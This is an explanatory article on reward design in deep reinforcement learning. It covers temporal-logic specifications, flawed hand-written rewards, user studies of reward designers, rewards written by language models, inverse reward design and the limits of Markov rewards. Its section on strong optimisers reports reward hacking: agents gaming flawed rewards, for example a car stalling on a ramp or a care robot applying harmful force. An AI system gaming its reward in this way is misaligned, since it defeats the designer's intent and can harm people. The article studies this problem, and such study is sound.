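# Reward design in deep reinforcement learning and the use of formal methods to define rewards

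## Reinforcement learning, reward and formal specification: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that yields more reward. Reward design means writing the function that produces these numbers so that the behaviour with the highest reward is also the behaviour the designer wanted. Formal methods are computer science techniques for stating requirements exactly and checking them by machine. Using these methods, the designer can instead state the task in a logic or as an automaton and let a program derive the reward from that statement.

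A warehouse robot starts at location A and must visit location X, return to A and then reach location E, without ever touching an obstacle. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on learning from logical task descriptions, uses a warehouse of this kind. Although a person understands the instruction at once, a learning algorithm needs it in another form.

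### Environments, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for choosing the starting state and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In the tutorial's warehouse, a state is the robot's pair of coordinates and an action is a velocity. If the wheels sometimes slip, the same command from the same spot can take the robot to different places, and the transition probabilities give the likelihood of each.

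A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. Following a policy in an MDP produces a run, which is a sequence of alternating states and actions. The same policy can produce many different runs by chance, so researchers compare policies by averages over runs.

What they average is some total of the rewards. A Markov reward function attaches a number to each transition (state, action, next state), without regard to earlier history. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards along a run, the discounted return is

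r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, and it also favours speed. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. One can also read γ as a guess about survival, with a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

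Two other totals are common. With a finite horizon, every episode lasts a fixed number of steps H, and the agent maximises the expected sum of H rewards, usually without a discount. The limit-average reward, used when interaction never stops, is the limit, as H grows without bound, of the expected sum of the first H rewards divided by H. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, ensure that this limit exists by assuming, roughly, that under any policy the process settles into a single long-run pattern of visits to states.

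The choice between these totals matters. Suppose one robot idles for its first ten thousand steps and then works exactly as well as a robot that started at once. Their limit-average rewards are equal, because a finite delay does not affect the limit average. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the return of the robot that idled is practically zero.

For the discounted return with a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Such a policy is not enough for the warehouse task if the state is only the robot's position, because the robot should leave A for X the first time and for E the second, and its position is the same both times.

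### What "deep" adds

Reinforcement learning assumes that the transition probabilities are unknown. The agent can only interact with a simulator or the real robot, either by resetting it to a starting state or by taking an action and observing the next state. If the designer knew all the probabilities and there were few states, standard algorithms could compute the best policy without trial and error.

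Q-learning is a classic method for this setting. The agent keeps a table that estimates, for each pair of state and action, the return from taking that action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves that pair's entry slightly towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent tries every pair infinitely often, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines*.

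A table cannot hold an entry for every value of a real-valued coordinate, and one indexed by camera images would be far too large. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which represents the estimates, the policy or a learned model of the environment. The network applies what it has learned about one state to similar states, which makes large and continuous state spaces manageable. However, deep Q-learning loses the guarantee of the tabular version and may fail to converge to an optimal policy, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. A theorem about which policy is best under a given reward therefore does not guarantee that a deep learner will find that policy.

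### Languages, automata and checkers

Formal methods developed around software and hardware whose failure would have serious consequences. They start from a language with an exact meaning. Its grammar defines which strings of symbols are statements, and its semantics defines which behaviours make each statement true. Two programs that correctly evaluate the same statement on the same behaviour must therefore give the same result.

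An automaton is another way to define a set of behaviours. It has finitely many states, reads a behaviour one step at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the behaviour. For the warehouse task, five states are enough: "X is next", "A is next", "E is next", "done" and "failed". The automaton starts in "X is next" and advances each time the robot reaches the place named in the current state. Contact with an obstacle sends it from any state to "failed", where it stays. A finite run succeeds if the automaton ends in "done". Reward machines, which a later section explains, are such automata that also output rewards.

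A model checker explores the reachable states of a system and produces a counterexample if one violates a required property (*Application of AI to formal methods*, 2024). A proof checker checks a formal mathematical proof and "will reject any invalid proof" (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025), including one that a language model made up.

Reinforcement learning mostly takes specification languages and automata from formal methods, and uses them for something weaker than verification. A model checker can determine whether a property holds in every possible execution because it has a model of the system. A learning agent has no such model, so its specification can only be used to score runs that have happened.

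### Traces and temporal logic

Logical formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are simple yes-or-no facts about the environment. The four in the warehouse example are atX, atA and atE, which are true when the robot is at the named location, and atO, which is true when it is touching an obstacle. A labelling function is the code or model that determines which propositions are true at each step. In simulation it may be a few lines that compare coordinates, but on a real robot it may be a vision system that makes mistakes. Some authors define it on the current state alone, while Toro Icarte and colleagues define it on the whole transition.

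Applied along a run, the labelling function yields a trace, the sequence of sets of true propositions. A successful run might have the trace

{atA}, {}, {}, {atX}, {}, {atA}, {}, {atE}

with empty sets for the steps in the aisles. The truth of a formula depends on the trace alone. Two routes with the same trace get the same verdict, however different they look on the warehouse floor.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, combines such propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a few operators about time. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

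| Operator | Symbols in use | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | ○φ or X φ | φ holds at the next step |
| eventually φ | ◇φ or F φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| always φ | □φ or G φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that |

"Next" and "until" suffice to define the other two: "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ".

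Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices for ever. If O₁ and O₂ stand for presence in each office, the requirement is □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂, which means that at every moment a visit to each office still lies ahead. No finite stretch of behaviour can confirm or refute this, whereas one visit is enough to confirm a plain "eventually" and one violation is enough to refute a plain "always".

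Many learning problems end after a fixed number of steps, and LTLf is a version of LTL for such finite traces. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) adopts it for this reason. The grammar is the same, but "later" now means "later and before the end", which changes the meaning of some formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that "always eventually φ" on a finite trace amounts to "φ holds at the last step". The office formula would then require the robot to finish in both offices at once. "Next" also has to be defined for the last step, which has no successor. De Giacomo and Vardi make it false there. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for these logics in the proof assistant Lean, calls this version strong next and also defines a weak next, which is true at the last step.

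### The warehouse task as a formula

In LTLf the robot's instruction becomes

◇(atX ∧ ◇(atA ∧ ◇atE)) ∧ □¬atO

The robot is at X at some point, later gets to A, and after that gets to E, and it never touches an obstacle. "Eventually" includes the present step, so the order is strict only because the three locations do not overlap.

The formula also settles something the English left open. A robot that drives through E first, and only then goes to X, A and E, satisfies it. If the designer wants E off limits until the return to A, the formula has to be longer:

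(¬atE U (atX ∧ (¬atE U (atA ∧ ◇atE)))) ∧ □¬atO

A specification assigns each run a 1 if the run satisfies it and a 0 if not. The learning problem is to find a policy that maximises the probability of a 1. This is the standard objective in current work. For example, *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from LTL formulas, defines an optimal policy this way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant in which the policy must satisfy the formula with probability at least p.

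Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the objective with a four-state MDP and the task "eventually reach the target". One action reaches the target immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise lands the agent in a trap. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. The first action satisfies the specification with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 1 for any ε > 0. Unlike the discounted return, this objective values a late success as much as an early one.

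### The same task as a naive reward function

A designer without temporal logic might instead give the robot these rewards at each step: +1 for being at X, +1 for being at A, +10 for being at E, −10 for touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. This looks reasonable because it covers every part of the instruction and gives the final goal the largest reward.

Suppose that each location is a single grid cell, that X and E lie 20 steps from A in opposite directions, that the robot may stand still, and that an episode has 200 steps with no discount. A robot that carries out the instruction reaches E at step 60 and stays there, for a total reward of 1,403. A robot that ignores X and drives straight to E arrives at step 20 and collects 1,801. If the designer responds by ending the episode on arrival at E, the full task yields 13, while staying at A for the whole episode yields 200. In both versions,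 the behaviour with the higher reward satisfies the formula with probability zero.

Rewarding A only after the robot has visited X would help, but that reward depends on history, so it is no longer Markov in the robot's position. Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and a separate section covers this limit.

### Specifying a task and shaping a reward

Jothimurugan and colleagues trace much of the trouble to reward engineering mixing two problems. Task specification defines what the agent should accomplish, while reward shaping determines which rewards will help it learn to do so. In the naive function, the +1 at X does both jobs badly, since it is there both because the agent must visit X and as a small encouragement on the way to E.

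A reward of 1 at the last step if the run satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise, is enough to specify the task. The expected reward then equals the probability of satisfaction, so the policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other. But this reward is hard to learn from. An untrained robot that moves at random would have to complete the entire route by luck before it received any reward other than 0, and a run that stops one cell short of E gets the same 0 as a run that never leaves A.

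The tutorial's remedy for a robot that has to reach a single region is a reward equal to minus the distance to that region, which gives feedback at every step. With E as the region, this reward would teach the warehouse robot to approach E quickly and skip X. It is sensible guidance for the last leg, but it does not correctly specify the task.

Separating the reward from the specification lets a team train the robot on whatever shaped reward helps it learn fastest, then run the finished policy a thousand times and count how many runs satisfy the formula. If the team has just the hand-written rewards of +1, +1, +10 and −10, it can only report the total. A total of 1,801 looks better than 1,403, but neither number measures how often the robot satisfies the formula.

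## Why designing a reward function is hard

In the warehouse example, arithmetic on paper was enough to show that the naive rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, but most reward functions are too complicated to check this way. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers seldom have to design a reward, because most of their studies use established benchmarks that come with one. Anyone who applies deep reinforcement learning to a new task has to write their own. They may reward the wrong things, or the right things in the wrong proportions, and usually need a complete training run to find out. An error that is harmless with a weak learner may also ruin the behaviour of a strong one.

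### Choosing what to reward

A reward function for driving may have to account for many things. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Omitting one of these gives it zero weight, so a reward that counts progress but ignores comfort doesn't penalize violent braking. Manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would also list different things, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the interests of such a group.

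They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten in detail, largely by writing to the authors. In 13 of the 19, the reward function rewarded driving habits as well as results. Some designers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, others for not changing lanes or for steering straight. A good driver breaks each of these habits at times, for instance to keep clear of an unpredictable pedestrian. Adding rewards for such habits is called reward shaping, and it can be done safely. For example, potential-based shaping, which a later section explains, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Eight of the ten papers examined in detail used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the task reward or discussed any guarantee that it was harmless.

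Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car a higher total.

The two rewards that passed did poorly on a finer test, which measures how much crash risk a reward makes worthwhile. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a toy example in which a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving breaks even with parking when the success probability p satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6. Under this reward, a car that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in six scores higher on average than one that stays parked.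 Knox and colleagues converted the break-even point of each published reward into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine made driving worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.

### Weighing goals against penalties

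Even a designer who has listed the right objectives still has to combine them into one number, usually a weighted sum. For example, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) describes the reward for a standard simulated walking robot, which combines terms for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. The weights determine how much of one term the robot should give up for more of another, and the designer rarely knows the right weights in advance.

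*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is also a chapter of Roy's thesis, shows how quickly the search for a suitable penalty weight becomes difficult. An agent had to navigate to a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. Every penalty weight the researchers tried enforced this rule, and many of them, between −0.1 and −2, also left navigation intact. They then added a rule against stepping in lava, which interferes with navigation much more. Most of the resulting policies either broke a rule or navigated badly, because an agent ignores a rule when the penalty is too low and neglects its task when the penalty is too high. The paper instead proposes constrained optimisation, in which the designer sets the permitted rate of violations and the algorithm adjusts the weight.

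The right weight may even change during training. A beginner facing a severe collision penalty might learn never to move, which could justify the lenient penalties in the driving papers. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but instead of keeping the penalty lenient, they suggest setting the true penalty at its real-world value and phasing it in as the driving improves, so that the final policy is trained with the true penalty.

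Intuition is a poor guide to choosing reward values, even in a very small problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent is free of hunger only in the step after it eats, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

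A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise specifies this task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to specify the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the best policy under that reward did not perform the task as well as possible.

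One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and that being both was worst, so it got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. For example, if the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it becomes thirsty, and then it receives −1 per step on the way back, whereas drinking gives it 0.3 at most steps without that risk. The participant ranked the states sensibly but did not add up the rewards an agent would collect by moving between them. Booth and colleagues heard this kind of ranking from 83% of participants, while only 30% talked about how rewards accumulate.

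### A training run for every attempt

In practice, designers find such mistakes by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and start again. All eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues had used this method. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about their latest reward, and 92% had designed it this way.

Each test of a reward function requires a training run. In the food-and-water world, a deep learning agent trains in 3 to 11 minutes. That was still too slow for Booth and colleagues to test all 5,196 rewards they had tried with tabular Q-learning, so they ran the deep algorithms on 107. On a robot simulator or a driving task, a designer has time for far fewer attempts.

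Trial and error also fits the reward to the algorithm the designer is using. For each of four algorithms, Booth and colleagues ranked the 107 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task, then compared the rankings. The six comparisons scored between −0.08 and 0.25, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A reward that worked well with one algorithm was therefore little more likely than the others to work well with a different algorithm. Agreement was similarly weak when they changed only the discount factor of one algorithm, but that result is harder to interpret because a new discount factor can change which policy is optimal.

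The participants overfitted too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The 68% may overstate the problem, because a discarded reward counted even if it did much better with only one of the three. But some of the losses were large. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over training with one algorithm and chose a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

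Readers of the papers can rarely check for any of this. Only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which could expose flaws in the reward after the designer has stopped changing it.

### What strong optimisers do with errors

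Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In a well-known case, an agent steering a boat in a racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames an agent that has correctly optimised a flawed reward function.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published the first systematic study of how reward hacking depends on the agent's ability, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on each flawed reward, and measured the results with the true one. They varied the size of the neural network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand and, in some tasks, the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.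 For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the agents began to behave in a different way.

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car that must merge onto a highway of simulated human drivers. The true aim includes short journeys for everyone, but the flawed reward measures average speed instead. Suppose that 20 cars must slow from 30 to 28 metres per second to let one car in. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 28 metres per second. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to traffic. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which earned a higher reward even though the stopped car never finished its journey.

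The highway case is extreme because its flawed and true rewards were negatively correlated. In most of the other cases, the two rewards were positively correlated across the runs that Pan and colleagues sampled, but hacking still occurred. So a designer who finds that a reward tracks the goal on ordinary behaviour still knows little about what happens under heavy optimisation. The drop in true reward also came with little warning. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, and each did little better than chance on at least one task.

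These experiments are old and used networks that are small by current standards, but the same problem occurs in 2026 in systems where a language model writes the reward.

### Scoring a reward without training an agent

The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, attacks the cost of each attempt. An expert compares pairs of runs and says which is better. The program then computes the return of each run under a proposed reward and counts the pairs on which the two orderings agree (P) and disagree (Q). The coefficient is

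(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward and Y₀ pairs that tie only for the expert. It runs from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for full agreement, and no agent has to train on the proposed reward.

In the toy driving example, we can compare four options: success, parking, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above parking, but a person would probably prefer parking. The reward function and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This score shows that something is wrong but not how serious it is, because it weights all pairs equally, even the one that involves risking lives to avoid parking.

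Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water world. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it, and reported less mental effort when they used it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own success measure, so it was more reliable than a ranking from a human expert would be.

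In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of finding eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. All the participants saw the returns their weights gave to a sample of the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

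Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Each adjustment had become easy, but weighting eight terms by hand was still slow. Participants did not choose what to reward, since the researchers supplied the eight terms and assumed they were enough. A strong optimiser may also produce behaviour unlike any of the compared clips, and the coefficient gives no information about such behaviour.

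### Rewards written by language models

Another approach is to automate the trial and error. In Eureka, a system from 2024, a language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes several reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task, shows the model how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and asks for a revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), which compares such systems, describes one round in which a simulated arm had to press a button. After a million steps of training on each of eight rewards, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

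Later systems change parts of this loop. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and, in its original form, has people judge the results. RDA, from 2026, uses no success score and instead has a vision-language model rate images of the behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the rewards from this line of work as typically far better than human-written ones. The paper compares six of the methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best on most groups of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart. The paper also tests 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped, including keeping the policy from the point in training when its reward peaked and summarising the feedback for the model. It introduces two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, built by adding five simple choices to RDA. They took first and second place over 21 tasks.

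This means the designer does not have to write the reward function or adjust its weights. It does not reduce the computation needed for each attempt, and a full search for ERA-U took 40 training runs. It also still requires a way to judge success. Eureka, REvolve and ERA-S select rewards by a benchmark score that somebody had to define beforehand, while RDA and ERA-U rely on a model's judgement of images.

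High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each policy had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. In simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural, with frantically flailing limbs. To check that the training was not the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned about as much reward. In a simulation of care robots, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the policies, and both had worked on the study, but the force measurement does not depend on their judgement.

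Human inspection also has limits. Raters' judgements of completion correlated closely with the benchmark score for simple arm tasks (0.78), but much less for the care robots (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26), where success depends on quantities such as contact force and speed that are hard to see in a video. A vision-language model that judges from images probably has the same difficulty. The researchers expect the gap between score and intention to widen as the search for rewards improves, unless the objective includes how a task is done.

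### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer tests a reward in certain situations and gets it roughly right for those. The agent should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only as weak evidence about situations the designer never considered.

In their example the designer trains a robot to reach a target over dirt paths, avoiding grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer never thinks of it, but the robot later meets some. Write w for the weights the designer truly has in mind and w̃ for the weights in the written reward. The method assumes that

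P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ])

where φ counts the features of a run (so many steps on grass, so many on dirt), the expectation is over runs of an agent that follows w̃ on the training map, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. Because the training map has no lava, weights that punish lava and weights that ignore it explain the written reward equally well, and the robot remains uncertain about lava. It draws a sample of possible weights and chooses the route that looks best under the least favourable of them, which leads it around the lava. In experiments this worked reliably when the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain. It still reduced the number of runs that touched lava when the robot had only raw sensor readings, and did less well when the designer had based the reward on a terrain classifier.

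Booth and colleagues provide some evidence that designers get the easy cases right but do not foresee the hard ones. In their study, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards were valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they lay in opposite corners. Five rewards failed even in the easier, adjacent layouts, and a method that assumes the designer's reward is right in those layouts cannot be expected to repair them.

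Inverse reward design helps when a new environment reveals something the designer left out of the reward function. It requires more computation, because the agent must solve planning problems to interpret the reward. It also needs features whose linear combination can approximate the true reward. Finally, it makes the agent cautious about good and bad surprises alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

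### Rewards learned from preferences

The designer can also give up writing the reward. People compare pairs of runs, and a program fits a reward function to their answers. The usual model says that if the runs A and B have total predicted rewards R(A) and R(B), a person prefers A with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

so a lead of 2 corresponds to a preference of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward function until the observed choices become as likely as possible. Developers have used this method to fine-tune language models, where it goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

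Learning a reward from comparisons relieves the designer of setting weights and, if the reward function is a neural network that reads raw observations, of listing terms as well. Whether the learned reward works as well as a hand-written one depends on the task. In their 2026 work on Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues learned eight reward weights from 148 comparisons. Agents landed on the pad in 50% of attempts when the weights were learned with the standard training method and in 70% with a new method based on the alignment coefficient, a difference that was not significant. With the simulator's own reward, they landed every time. For a simulated hopping robot, agents scored about 1,000 with a neural network reward trained on thousands of comparisons, against 2,540 with the true reward. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, however, agents' fastest laps averaged 271 seconds with the reward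 learned by the new method, against 276 with the default reward. That problem was narrower, since the researchers labelled the comparisons by lap time and learned only the weight for progress along the track.

Learning a reward also introduces new errors that a strong optimiser can exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that an output is truly acceptable and s is an irrelevant feature that the people giving preferences happened to favour. Suppose α is 0.8. An output with q = 0.9 and s = 0 gets 0.72, while one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76. The optimiser picks the second output, which is less likely to be acceptable, even though most of the reward's weight is on q. The paper constructs a case in which training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even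 though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical study from 2022, finds that a proxy for the true reward is safe to optimise only under very demanding conditions. It therefore suggests treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy, not as specifications of the task.

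## Tasks that no Markov reward function can express

Designers who tune, generate or learn a reward function assume that a correct one exists. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis does not specify what counts as a goal or what the number may depend on. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition. Researchers have found tasks, some of them very simple, that no Markov reward can express.

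### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who learns from the rewards she writes. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
- as an order on policies, which may rank some as excellent, some as passable and some as bad, and leave others unranked;
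- as an order on runs of a fixed length, for example "reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least the subgoal in under 20".

The environment is a finite MDP with a fixed discount factor, and the policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an order if the returns follow that order. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three ways of stating a task, there is a task that no Markov reward function can express.

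Some of these failures are harmless, but others are harder to dismiss. In the harmless kind, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. They always earn the same return, so no reward function can make one acceptable and the other not. Few people would consider this a flaw in reward functions, because the two policies behave identically.

### The XOR example

In one example, an environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent starts in s₀ and alternates between the states whichever action it takes. Policy 12 takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way. Alice wants the agent to use a different action in each state, so she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. The example is named after "exclusive or", the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

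Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two states. With γ = 0.9, d₀ is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and d₁ is 0.9 times that, or about 4.74. Because the actions do not affect the agent's movement, these numbers are the same for every policy. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the four returns are

V(11) = d₀R(s₀, a₁) + d₁R(s₁, a₁)
V(22) = d₀R(s₀, a₂) + d₁R(s₁, a₂)
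V(12) = d₀R(s₀, a₁) + d₁R(s₁, a₂)
V(21) = d₀R(s₀, a₂) + d₁R(s₁, a₁)

The same four terms appear in the top two lines as in the bottom two, so

V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21)

If 12 and 21 are both optimal, with return V*, the right-hand side is 2V*. Neither 11 nor 22 can have a return above V*, so each must have a return of exactly V*, and all four policies tie. If Alice instead gives a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₀ and 1 for a₂ in s₁, policy 12 has a return of 10, but 21 has a return of 0 and the two policies she rejects have returns of 5.26 and 4.74.

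Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. The XOR task still cannot be expressed, because the combined return of 12 and 21 would have to exceed that of 11 and 22, and the two totals are equal. But the looser requirement makes some other tasks expressible. If Alice rejects only 22, she can give a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in both states. The three acceptable policies then have returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and 22 has a return of 0. Under the strict requirement this task is impossible too, because if the three acceptable policies had equal returns, 22 would have the same return.

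Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not make the XOR task expressible either. With a Markov reward, the best action in s₁ cannot depend on which of two equally good actions the agent takes in s₀.

The instruction "always move in the same direction" is a more natural example. On a grid where the state is the agent's cell, four policies satisfy it: always left, always right, always up and always down. Whether a step to the left obeys the instruction depends on how the agent moves in other cells, but a Markov reward for that step cannot depend on those moves. Therefore, no Markov reward ranks these four policies above all others.

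### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

A program can check whether a suitable reward exists for a given environment and task. As in the XOR example, a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on each reward is the discounted number of times the policy takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state. Alice's requirements are therefore linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can solve them.

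Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues first lists the "fringe", every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It computes the discounted state visits for the acceptable and fringe policies. It then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, the algorithm outputs the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that no Markov reward expresses the task.

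Checking the fringe is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must include a fringe policy, so if the acceptable policies have higher returns than every fringe policy, they also have higher returns than all other unacceptable policies.

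The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of its input, but the input includes every transition probability and a list of the acceptable policies. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, so nobody could write down a full ranking of them. A designer who can list the acceptable policies could also just run one of them, so the algorithm is more useful for studying what rewards can express than for designing them. It also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

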